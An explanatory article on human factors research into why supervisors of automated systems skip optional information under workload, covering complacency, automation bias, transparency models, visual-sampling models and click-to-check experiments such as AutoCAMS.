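# Why supervisors of automated systems leave optional information unread under heavy workload

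## What optional information is and how supervisors come to miss it

In the study of automation, optional information is information that people overseeing an automated system don't have to consult to do their job. It may be behind a button, on a second page or in a corner of the screen. Skipping it usually does no harm, because the automation is usually right. But when the automation is wrong, the evidence is often in the optional information, and a supervisor who hasn't consulted it may approve the mistake. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have found this problem in aircraft, power plants, hospitals and military control stations. Many of them think supervisors check least when they are busiest.

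In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues gave students a small version of such a job, choosing uncrewed vehicles for search missions. On each mission, a map shows a search area and two vehicles, which may fly, drive or sail. Each vehicle is scored on its travel time, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it burns. Lower scores are better, and percentage weights set how much each one counts. Yellow symbols on the map mark conditions, such as rain, that change the scores of any vehicle whose path crosses them. Software called the Recommender uses the same data to propose one vehicle as Plan A. On a fifth of the missions it proposes the wrong one, because it has left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect.

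Suppose arrival time carries most of the weight, the vehicles are equal on everything else, and lower scores are better. In this made-up example, vehicle 1 has a time score of 20 and vehicle 2 has 24, but rain on vehicle 1's path adds 8, so vehicle 2 is the better choice by 24 to 28. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and proposes vehicle 1. In the second of the two experiments, the panel with the Recommender's working stays closed until the student clicks "yes". The panel shows vehicle 1's bar at 20 with no rain symbol on top, so a student who opens it and compares it with the map can see what went wrong. Without opening it, the student can still catch the error and choose Plan B, but only by working out the scores from the map within the mission's 30 seconds.

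### Supervisory control and the ways information arrives

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it strictly as an arrangement in which a computer runs a control loop by itself, reading sensors and acting on the world, while one or more people set its starting conditions, monitor it, adjust it now and then and receive information from it. A pilot using autopilot is one example. Their broader definition includes computers that condense data for display and turn a person's general commands into detailed actions, without immediate feedback to the supervisor. In both cases the computer stands between the person and the process, so much of what the supervisor knows comes through the machine they have to check.

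In the short, undated essay *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Optional information matters most for monitoring and diagnosis, which compete with everything else the supervisor is doing.

A convoy simulation at the US Army Research Laboratory illustrates that competition. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues put each participant in charge of their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. When the convoy neared possible trouble, a software agent named RoboLeader proposed a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. Its proposals were right 66% of the time. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and a commander sent messages confirming a hazard or reporting that it had cleared. Throughout,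 the participant also had to search the vehicles' camera feeds for threats.

RoboLeader's proposal is pushed information, meaning it appears without anyone asking for it. The hazard icons are already on the screen, but a participant absorbed in the camera feeds may never glance at them. Whether the participant notices them depends partly on their salience, or how strongly they stand out from their surroundings. In the vehicle task, the student has to request the Recommender's working. The time and effort of reaching and reading that information is its access cost. Even if the request takes only one click, the student must first decide that the explanation is worth having.

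Pushing information removes that decision, but the supervisor then depends on the system to raise the matter at the right moment. A well-known scale of automation levels, which Wright and colleagues paraphrase, treats the two arrangements as separate levels. At one level the system informs the human only if asked, and at the next level towards full automation, only if the computer decides to.

### Not opening, not looking, not taking in

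The student in the vehicle task can miss the rain by never opening the panel. This failure is the easiest to measure because software can log every click. The participant in the convoy has nothing to open, but can miss a hazard icon by not looking at the map while the icon is there. An eye tracker can detect that. Someone can also look straight at vehicle 1's bar without noticing that a symbol is missing. The panel shows what went into the calculation but doesn't mark errors, so the student still has to compare this information with the map.

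Eye tracking gives limited evidence of whether people take in what they look at. Wright and colleagues recorded how often and for how long participants' eyes rested on a point, but they note that such data are hard to interpret. Long fixations generally go with deeper processing, yet studies of vigilance suggest that they can also mean boredom or daydreaming. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) review eye-tracking work in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. They also describe two unsuccessful attempts to solve the problem by moving the automated task to the centre of the display, and conclude that attention matters as well as where the eyes point. That is a reasonable reading, although a central position makes looking easier without guaranteeing it.

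Designers need to distinguish these failures because a fix for one may not fix another. A panel that is always open saves the supervisor a click but doesn't help a supervisor who never looks at it. A flashing border may draw the eyes without improving how well the supervisor processes the information. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that letting supervisors choose to see information would help, because people who ask for information presumably think it valuable and so might process it more thoroughly than information that is always shown. But when a panel opens only on a click, the supervisor has to suspect that an explanation is needed before seeing the explanation that would arouse that suspicion.

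### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers mostly call these failures complacency or automation bias. According to Merritt and colleagues, definitions of complacency generally agree on three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than is optimal or than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result.

The last condition causes trouble because some researchers infer complacency only when an error has slipped through. Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular, since it defines a behaviour partly by its outcome. On that approach, a supervisor who never checked a faultless machine would not count as complacent, but one who checked at a sensible rate and happened to look away at the wrong moment would. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they ought to, which requires a formal standard for the right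 rate. Leaving a panel closed is therefore not complacent in itself, since turning to other work may be rational when that work is pressing and the automation is highly reliable.

Automation bias concerns the decision more than the monitoring. Mosier and colleagues define it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, adopts this definition. Mosier and colleagues derive two kinds of error from it. In a commission error, the person follows automated advice that is wrong, as the student does when accepting vehicle 1. In an omission error, the person fails to notice a problem because the automation did not detect it. The student would have made an omission error if the Recommender had been a rain alarm that stayed silent and the student had sent vehicle 1 for that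 reason, even though the rain symbol was visible on the map.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define the two errors similarly. Merritt and colleagues, however, use "omission" for a failure to act on an accurate signal, so counts of omission errors in different papers may not cover the same events. Chen and colleagues also suggest measuring reliance and compliance separately, reliance by the number of sources an operator consults and compliance by whether the operator then does what the agent proposes. An operator who consults only the agent relies on it heavily, even while rejecting most of its plans. By this measure, leaving optional information unread counts as reliance, and how often people agree with the automation is a poor guide to it.

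Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed both literatures and concluded that they describe different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. In the vehicle task, a student who accepts vehicle 1 without opening the panel or studying the map fits both terms, because the student checks too little and lets the advice replace thought. A person who reads everything and still defers to the machine shows automation bias but not complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

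### Levels of transparency, and why designers hold some back

Chen and colleagues wrote their report for the US Army to set out what a machine should show about itself. By transparency they mean the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, grasps what they mean together and projects what will happen next. The situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, lists what the agent should display to support each of these:

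- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent has taken into account.
- Level 3 covers what the agent projects, including likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the forecast.

For the convoy, Level 1 would be the proposed detour, Level 2 would be the report of dense fog that prompted it, and Level 3 would be the expected result of taking it. In the vehicle task, the display that students see by default corresponds roughly to Level 1, and the panel that opens when they click adds Levels 2 and 3.

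In Endsley's theory, each level of situation awareness depends on the one below. Chen and colleagues drop that requirement and argue that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. They want operators' trust to match how well the agent performs, so greater transparency should lower trust in an unreliable agent.

A designer who accepts this model has reasons to hide the upper levels until someone asks for them. Chen and colleagues expect workload, the demand on the supervisor's time and attention, to rise as there is more information to read and process. Tatasciore and colleagues add that in real operations a full explanation may clutter the display or take significant time to load. (They left both problems out of their experiments because students in a pilot study were already reluctant to ask for more.) In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency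 On Complacent Behavior* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues judged that the fullest version of an agent's explanation had probably overwhelmed participants in the laboratory. Concern about overload also led Vered, Howe and colleagues, in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (2020), to compare explanations that people request as needed with explanations that they must step through in a fixed order.

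Showing supervisors more information does not necessarily add to their workload, however. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found a promising effect of transparency, without added mental workload, where people supervised agents or responded to their proposals. One plausible reason is that extra information, though it takes effort to read, can make an agent easier to judge. The effort also depends on how the information is presented. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which vehicles that would arrive sooner have larger icons, and the opacity of each icon shows how well the vehicle's equipment fits the mission. An operator can see at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. Clutter and loading time are still fair reasons to keep a panel closed, but a designer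 cannot assume that an open one would tire the supervisor.

Permanently displaying the information does not prevent all errors either. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that greater transparency can make people more accurate but also more inclined to agree with the automation's advice, including when it is wrong.

### Do load and risk make neglect worse?

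*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* asserts that complacency and automation bias tend to increase when workload and stakes are high. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 medical paper, says people are least likely to catch a decision system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) is more cautious. It suggests that busy operators may stop tracking how well the automation performs and rely on earlier impressions, weighing the effort of getting information against its usefulness. Participants in that study had only one task, so its suggestion about busier settings is a conjecture.

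The assumption also shaped a questionnaire that Merritt and colleagues wrote to measure people's tendency towards complacency. They set many of the items in situations of high workload because they suspected that respondents with no reason to neglect monitoring would all say they monitored often.

Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to multiple-task load, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. This finding is substantial, but comparing one task with several does not establish that neglect keeps growing as the load grows. The comparison also leaves out risk. Each look delays more work when a supervisor is busy, but it is also more useful when a mistake would be dangerous. Emergencies tend to increase both the delay and the benefit, and we cannot tell by reasoning alone which outweighs the other. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people verify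 advice more when the stakes are higher, although stated risk made no difference to how often their own students asked for the explanation.

The question is whether studies have shown that supervisors open, look at and absorb less optional information as workload or risk rises, or whether researchers have mostly assumed it. The most direct test varies workload or risk, keeps the available information the same and measures how much supervisors check. Error rates alone are not enough, because a busy supervisor can check the information properly and still make a bad decision.

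## Models of how often a supervisor should look

Judging whether a supervisor is complacent requires a standard for how often they should check. Engineers have been trying to calculate one since the 1950s, starting with how often pilots should look at their instruments. In the early models, how often to look depends on how fast a displayed quantity changes. Later models also include the harm from missing a change and the time and effort of looking, which both matter more when the supervisor has to click to see the information.

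### A rule from signal theory

John Senders, a psychologist who studied how pilots divide their attention, began with an ideal observer who must be able to redraw the whole movement of a dial's pointer from occasional glances. How often this observer must look depends on the movement's bandwidth, W, which is the frequency of its fastest component in cycles per second (hertz, or Hz).

Suppose the observer looks f times a second at regular intervals, and the pointer swings as a sine wave of frequency W. The reading at look number k is sin(2πWk/f). A pointer swinging at frequency f − W would give sin(2πk − 2πWk/f), which equals −sin(2πWk/f), the same readings with the sign reversed. So if a pointer swings 0.4 times a second and the observer looks once every two seconds, the readings also fit a pointer that swings 0.1 times a second and starts in the opposite direction. The observer can rule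 out the second pointer only if f − W is higher than any frequency the signal contains. The highest is W, so f must be more than 2W. Real pointer movements are sums of many sine waves, none faster than W, so the same limit applies to them.

Senders applied the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem to people watching dials. An observer must look at a dial whose signal has bandwidth W at least 2W times per second, or half as often if they can read the pointer's speed as well as its position.

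In a report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, turned the rule into a measure of workload. At the minimum rate, each look has to take in log₂(A/E) bits of information, where A is the typical size of the pointer's swings and E is the reading error that the task allows. They assumed that a look lasts a fixed time C plus K seconds per bit. One dial then takes up this share of the observer's time:

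T = 2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

The total load is the sum of the shares for all the dials. In a made-up example, K is 0.1 seconds, C is 0.2 seconds, and the swings are eight times the allowed error. Each look then takes in 3 bits and lasts half a second. A dial with a bandwidth of 0.2 Hz needs 0.4 looks a second, which takes 20% of the observer's time. Five such dials take all of the observer's time, and no schedule of looking can keep up with six.

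Senders and colleagues conceded that few real observers need to redraw a signal. Most are check-reading, the report's term for finding out whether a value is still within its limits. They don't need to look at a dial that never comes near its limit, however fast it moves. Senders and colleagues explained that 2W had worked in an earlier laboratory test because the dials there all had the same limits and swings of the same size, and so differed only in bandwidth.

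### What people watching dials did

In that earlier test, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The dials' bandwidths ran from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, report that Senders fitted the line 0.05 + 2.44W looks per second to the results, which is close to the rule. In later experiments, five high school students watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, and the line became 0.18 + 0.61W. For the slowest of the six dials, the first formula gives 0.12 looks per second and the second gives 0.20. For the fastest, they give 1.22 and 0.47.

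| Bandwidth | Looks per second by the 2W rule | Four-dial line | Six-dial line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.48 Hz | 0.96 | 1.22 | 0.47 |

With six dials, the students looked at the slowest dial about once every 5 seconds, 3.3 times as often as the rule requires (once every 17 seconds). They looked at the fastest dial half as often as required. The line for four dials is above the rule at both ends, at 2 times the required rate for the slow signal and 1.3 times for the fast one. The slow-signal figure is an extrapolation, because 0.03 Hz is slower than any dial in that experiment.

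The bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both experiments, so by the 2W rule both groups needed a total of 2.4 looks a second. The four-dial line gives about 3.1 and the six-dial line about 1.8. By Senders's measure of demand, the six dials were no harder to watch, yet the students looked less often than the rule required, and the shortfall was on the dials that changed fastest. Senders suggested that the students were overloaded, that they forgot what the slow dials had shown and had to look again, and that they were reading speed as well as position. The last idea fits the fastest dial well, since an observer who reads speed needs 0.48 looks a second and the line gives 0.47. But it can't explain why the same rule held with four dials and failed with six.

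Senders's cameras could not record the pointers and the eyes in sync, so he never learned whether a reading affected when people looked again. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 university students and an eye tracker that recorded eye position 2,000 times a second. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar at every crossing. The average rates of looking matched Senders's closely, with a slope of about 0.6 and an intercept of about 0.2. Senders's students had trained for at least ten hours, but Eisma's practised for only 20 seconds on a single dial, so it is hard to see how they could have learned six bandwidths.

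The students were responding to the pointers' position and speed. A student was two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Students also looked more at pointers that were moving fast, and when a normally slow pointer moved quickly, they looked at it about as much as at the fast dials. Eisma and colleagues call this conditional sampling and think people notice the movement in peripheral vision before they look directly at it.

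The slope of the line also depended on the layout. It was 1.00 with the fastest dials in the middle of the screen and 0.44 with them towards the corners. The two fastest dials were about 18 cm apart in the first arrangement and about 40 cm apart in the second. In the second arrangement, students looked less at the fast dials and more at the slow ones, which were now easier to reach.

In the replication, people with almost no training could spread their looks sensibly over six dials, but they seem to have done it by noticing movement in their peripheral vision. A closed panel of optional information shows no movement, so a supervisor deciding whether to open it has only memory and an estimate of how likely it is that something has gone wrong.

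### Instruments in a queue

Jaime Carbonell, who worked with Senders, built that kind of estimate into a model of a pilot. He treated the instruments as customers in a queue and the pilot's gaze as the only server. Looking at one instrument delays looking at the others, and the pilot tries to keep the total risk from the waiting instruments low. Senders, Carbonell and Ward described and tested the model in *Human Visual Sampling Processes* (1969).

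Each instrument i has a cost Cᵢ, the harm done if its value passes a danger mark, and a probability Pᵢ that the value has passed the mark since the pilot last looked. Straight after a look, the pilot knows the value. From then on uncertainty grows, partly because the aircraft may drift and partly because the pilot forgets, and Pᵢ rises with it. A reading close to the danger mark makes it rise sooner. The total risk of looking at nothing is

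C = Σ CᵢPᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)

and the pilot's best choice is the instrument with the largest term in the sum. Dividing by 1 − Pᵢ makes the term shoot up as the probability nears 1. Suppose instrument A has a cost of 1 and a probability of 0.9, and instrument B has a cost of 10 and a probability of 0.3. Simply multiplying gives 0.9 and 3, which would send the pilot to B. Carbonell's formula gives 9 and 4.3, which puts A first. A cheap instrument can wait a long time but not for ever. A fuel gauge, which changes slowly but can be disastrous to misjudge, gets its looks because of its cost.

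Three experienced pilots flew instrument approaches in a ground simulator with electrodes beside their eyes to record where they looked. Over seven stretches of flight, each about 100 seconds long, the model's share of looks for each instrument differed from the pilot's by an average of 1 to 3.6 percentage points. The match was close, but the researchers had tuned the model to improve it. They took its costs from the pilots' questionnaires and adjusted other constants in trial runs. One pilot erased his first answers and wrote new ones, but the researchers used the erased answers because they fitted his behaviour better. The test therefore shows that a pilot's looking can be described as a queue ordered by risk, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could predict a new pilot's looking. Senders and colleagues thought it too early to use the model for design.

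The same flights exposed a weakness in the 2W rule. One pilot kept such tight control on the final approach that his needles hardly moved. From that movement, the rule predicts that he would seldom look at them, but they were still because he was constantly looking and correcting. An autopilot also holds the needles still. Senders and colleagues expected someone overseeing an automatic system to behave like a person watching dials, which would mean looking only as often as the visible movement required, and therefore rarely. If so, automation that is working well removes the movement that would otherwise draw the supervisor's eyes.

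Queueing also explains why extra work causes even careful supervisors to miss things. In their 1966 report, Senders and colleagues pointed out that an observer with one source of information can look at it whenever necessary and will miss almost nothing. With two or more unrelated sources, some will need a look at the same moment, and one of them has to wait. The chance of a clash rises with the number and length of the looks needed. The observer misses any event that begins and ends during the wait.

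### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Christopher Wickens and colleagues brought these influences together in 2003 in the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its usual additive form, the chance that a person looks at an area A is

P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

S is how strongly the area stands out, EF is the effort of getting to it, EX is how often the person expects something to change there, and V is how much the information matters to the task. The lowercase letters are weights that the researcher sets or estimates. Effort is the only term that is subtracted. Some versions multiply expectancy by value, which makes more sense for an area that changes constantly but has no bearing on the task.

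Expectancy and value are easy to confuse in practice. Around 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and took how often they looked at an instrument as a sign of its importance. Neville Moray later objected that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest. Fitts's team couldn't check this because they had not recorded the readings. Eisma and colleagues couldn't separate expectancy from value either, because all their dials were equally important.

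Salience and effort describe the display, so setting their weights to zero leaves only expectancy and value, which describe what a knowledgeable person would want to know. The result, which researchers call the EV model, is a standard for where people should look. In *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021) used it to assess 61 anaesthesiologists who wore eye trackers while anaesthetising a simulated patient. Three specialists supplied the expectancies and values. The doctors' gaze fitted the model well overall, with no difference between juniors and seniors, and doctors whose gaze fitted it better noticed more of the changes in the patient.

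But in general the doctors noticed little. The researchers had staged the changes for the hardest phase, when the doctor guides a breathing tube into the windpipe, and the patient's heart rate then fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute. Shortly before, while ventilating the patient by mask, juniors had spent 34% of their time looking at the monitoring equipment and seniors 23%. During the intubation both groups spent less than 1%. These doctors weren't supervising automation, and they had good reason to watch the patient's throat while placing the tube. But even specialists almost stopped looking at the monitor when another task required them to look elsewhere, although it was in the room and they could read it without a click.

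A good fit to the EV model is a limited standard. It compares shares of time, so it can't show whether someone looked at the right moment, and it reflects any mistakes the specialists made about what matters. In his thesis, *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, Eisma (2021) found SEEV an excellent tool for organising results but wanted it to include the shortcuts people use, such as assuming that the nearer of two aircraft will reach a crossing point first.

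### When a check is worth its time

In SEEV, effort discourages people from looking. Thomas Sheridan instead weighed the effort of a look against its benefit. His 1970 paper *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* gives a procedure for finding how long to wait between looks to get the highest payoff, assuming the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available. In this method, called Bayesian preposterior analysis, the supervisor considers everything a look might reveal before taking it, works out the best response to each result, and averages the payoffs according to how likely the results are. The value of the look is the amount by which this average exceeds the payoff from acting without looking, and the look is worthwhile only if that value outweighs the effort.

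In a simple model, each look causes a loss c by taking the supervisor away from other work. The process drifts at random after each reset, so the expected loss per second from drift grows steadily at a rate h. If the supervisor looks every T seconds, the average loss per second is c/T from looking plus hT/2 from drift. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/h). With c = 8 and h = 1, the best interval is 4 seconds. If the supervisor gets busier and c quadruples, the best interval doubles to 8 seconds. If h also quadruples, the best interval returns to 4 seconds. An emergency that raises c and h by the same factor therefore doesn't change how often the supervisor should look.

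Much optional information concerns a single decision, such as whether to accept a plan, and for that the calculation is shorter. Let p be the chance that the automation is wrong, q the chance that checking would reveal the error, L the loss if the error goes through, t the seconds a check takes, and r the value of a second spent on other work. If finding an error prevents the whole loss, and checking never leads the supervisor to reject a correct output, then checking pays when

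p × q × L > r × t

If p = 0.02, q = 0.6, L = 500 and t = 10, the left side, the expected gain from checking, is 6. In a quiet period, when a second is worth 0.2, the check takes time worth 2, so the supervisor should make it. In a busy period, when a second is worth 1, it takes time worth 10, so the supervisor should skip it. Checking stops being worthwhile once a second is worth more than 0.6. Under these assumptions, a sensible supervisor checks less under heavy workload, with no change in trust or diligence.

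If the loss rises to 5,000, the gain from checking becomes 60, and checking is worthwhile in both periods. A busy supervisor should therefore skip the check when the loss is the smaller one and make it when the loss is the larger one, but can do so only if the two kinds of decision look different before the panel opens. Suppose one decision in ten carries the larger loss and nothing on the screen marks it. Over ten decisions in the busy period, checking everything gains 114 and costs 100, for a net gain of 14. A supervisor who knew which decision carried the larger loss would check only that one, gaining 60 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 50. Knowing the stakes is therefore worth 36 in this example. An alert could identify the high-stakes decisions, if its designers can find a good threshold.

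The supervisor must also estimate p, and the estimate changes with experience. Suppose a supervisor starts with an estimate equivalent to having seen one error in 50 outputs. After n more outputs without an error, a standard Bayesian estimate of p is 1/(50 + n). After 50 correct outputs, the estimate falls from 2% to 1%, and with L = 500 the expected gain from a check falls from 6 to 3. After 100, the gain is down to 2, and checking is no longer worthwhile even in the quiet period. With L = 5,000, checking would stop being worthwhile for a busy supervisor after 250 correct outputs.

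The conclusion may be wrong even though each step is reasonable. A machine that errs on 2% of its outputs has about a 13% chance of producing 100 correct ones in a row. A run of successes is also poor evidence about new conditions, such as the first day of bad weather or the first day after a software update. And the supervisor may be counting errors as successes. With q = 0.6, a supervisor who checks still misses four errors in ten, and an unchecked output usually looks fine unless the harm shows up quickly. A supervisor who stops opening the panel because errors seem rare no longer sees the evidence that could correct that belief.

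### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed signal can't show that a supervisor sampled badly, because even the best possible sampling misses some signals. Investigators often infer complacency from a missed warning. To call behaviour complacent, Moray and Inagaki wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that anyone who makes the charge has to show that the supervisor looked less often than an optimal observer would have.

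The models bear this out. If the best interval between looks is 20 seconds and a warning light stays on for 5, a supervisor who keeps perfectly to the schedule will miss three warnings in four. In the busy period of the example above, with L = 500, the best policy is never to check. Over 1,000 decisions that supervisor lets through about 20 errors. Checking everything would cut the number to 8, but the lost time would cost more than the 12 errors it prevented. The dial watchers give a real case. Eisma's students looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the 2W rule requires, and they still responded in time to only 31% of its crossings. (A response counted only within half a second of the crossing, so some of the misses were probably late or early presses.)

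Moray and Inagaki's test is hard to apply. Experimenters can count clicks to find out how often people checked, but to say that people should have checked more, they also need a value for every term in the formula. They can set some of these values by paying participants for correct answers and fining them for slow ones. In an accident inquiry, investigators may only be able to guess the value of the supervisor's other work at that moment.

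Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models monitoring in a flight simulation where people do several tasks at once, one of them automated. It defines the optimal way to divide looks among the tasks and assigns a penalty to participants' actual monitoring. Bagheri and Jamieson found that the optimal strategy should be the same however reliable the automation is. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had incurred a higher penalty, as a theory of complacency would predict, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made it less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

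The trend counts against the complacency account but doesn't rule it out. People usually get better at dividing their attention with practice, and that improvement could hide a growing neglect of the automated task. The finding about reliability also seems to conflict with the formula above, in which a lower p makes each check worth less, possibly because the two models count different events. Disturbances may arrive at the same rate however many of them the automation corrects, so a supervisor watching gauges for disturbances needs to look just as often. But more reliable automation makes fewer mistakes, so a supervisor looking for those mistakes has fewer to find. Whether a researcher judges a supervisor complacent can therefore depend on which of these tasks the researcher takes to be the job.

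Critics of the optimal-sampling defence also reply that people may misjudge p and L. Suppose errors occur on 2% of outputs and cost 5,000 each, but a busy supervisor believes they occur on 0.2%. The supervisor estimates the gain from a check at 6, which is less than its cost of 10, and skips the check, although the true gain is 60. The decision is correct given the supervisor's belief, but at the true error rate the supervisor is checking far too little.

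There is some evidence that people sample badly even when the costs are explicit. In an experiment reported in *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose how far ahead to predict before sampling it again, with a charge for each sample and a penalty for error. They departed from the optimal strategy in consistent ways. For example, they were reluctant to choose a long interval when it was best, so they sampled too often. This is the opposite of complacency and suggests that misjudgement alone does not always lead to neglect. But the participants had only one task and could see the signal's value each time they sampled it. A supervisor with several tasks, a closed panel and a long run of apparently correct outputs has more reason to sample too rarely.

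## Experiments in which checking takes a click

Dietrich Manzey and other psychologists in Berlin ran a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft whose instruments were mostly blank until clicked. They logged which readings people opened before accepting an automated diagnosis. In the two largest experiments, people opened over 90% of the readings they needed to catch a mistake, but many still approved a wrong diagnosis.

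### A life-support system with hidden readings

The simulation, AutoCAMS, models the air supply of a space capsule. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* traces the software to a program for the European Space Agency, which wanted to study performance and mental stress in a closed cabin. Automatic subsystems keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges. From time to time a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. A red master alarm then comes on, and a clock counts the seconds. The participant has to diagnose the fault and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, after which the alarm light turns green if the order was correct. If the order was wrong, the light stays red, and the participant has to keep the subsystem in range by hand until the right repair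 is finished.

An aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) pushes a diagnosis to the participant along with the alarm. The evidence for or against the diagnosis is optional: the tank levels, the flow through the valves and a graph of each subsystem's recent history. Each appears only when the participant clicks on it and disappears after 10 seconds. Every fault has its own symptoms, so a trained person can verify most diagnoses with two to four readings. The hardest cases need two readings and two control actions, because two possible faults look alike until the participant intervenes and watches how the system responds.

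Meanwhile, the participant must also record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click a "communication link" icon as fast as possible whenever it appears, about twice a minute. Checking a reading takes one click plus the time to find and interpret it, while the alarm clock is running.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) analysed the task to identify the necessary readings, which confirm or refute a diagnosis beyond doubt. A person's score is the percentage of necessary readings they opened between the alarm and their first repair order, counting any control actions the check requires. Opening other readings doesn't raise the score. A second score covers a longer list of relevant readings, including some that are useful but not necessary.

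This method partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because the score doesn't depend on whether the person catches the error. But the score still compares each person's checking with a complete check every time, however much time or effort that takes. That standard is fair in these experiments mainly because the experimenters told participants that AFIRA was highly reliable but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

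### The first wrong diagnosis

The first of the two 2012 experiments had 56 engineering students, who learned the system in a session of four and a half hours and passed a test on its faults. On the second day they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The students formed four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. The other three worked by hand in the first and last blocks and had AFIRA's help in the three between. AFIRA gave one of these groups only a diagnosis. For another it also listed the actions to take, and for the last it carried out those actions itself once the participant confirmed the diagnosis.

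With AFIRA, students ordered the right repair at the first attempt almost 100% of the time, compared with 81% to 87% when everyone was working by hand in the first block. They also checked its work, opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings. This figure did not fall significantly over the three blocks, although students opened fewer of the wider set of relevant readings. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as students learning which readings were necessary and no longer opening the rest. An experimenter who had recorded only the wider set would have seen checking decline and might have attributed it to growing complacency.

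Students checked complex faults less thoroughly. They carried out 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium complexity and 91.1% for the most complex. The group whose AFIRA also carried out the repair accounted for most of the shortfall on the complex faults. These students opened the readings but tended to skip the control actions that would have distinguished one fault from another. They averaged 20.9 seconds to identify a fault, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups, although all three received the same diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students stopped carrying out actions while checking because they never had to carry out any after sending a repair order.

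Haste is another possible explanation, because this group could finish the whole job by clicking to confirm. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, using essentially the same task, had the opposite result. People with the most automated aid spent longer checking than those with a less automated one. That aid waited for a fixed time so that participants could veto its plan, and confirming quickly would have gained them nothing. Manzey and colleagues caution that the difference in time pressure, along with strong practice effects, makes that result hard to interpret. The difference in time pressure may still interest designers, because checking during a fixed wait adds almost no time to the task.

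At the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses, AFIRA gave a wrong one. Six of the 14 students who received only diagnoses accepted it, as did seven of those who also received a list of actions and five of those whose AFIRA did the repair. In total, 18 of the 42 students (43%) accepted it. The differences between these three groups were well within what chance would produce. In the group without AFIRA, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

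Practice may explain part of that gap, because by then the unaided students had been diagnosing faults by hand for almost four blocks and the aided students for only one. But the aided students had been right more than four times in five in their first block, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain an error rate of 43%. The wrong diagnosis seems to have misled them.

Incomplete checking was not the main reason students accepted the error. Of the 18 who accepted it, 11 had opened every necessary reading and seven had not. Overall, the students who caught the error had not opened a significantly larger share of the readings than those who missed it.

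### Looking without taking in

The two groups did differ in how long they spent on each reading they opened. While AFIRA was right, their times were about equal. When its diagnosis was wrong, the participants who caught the error spent much longer on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

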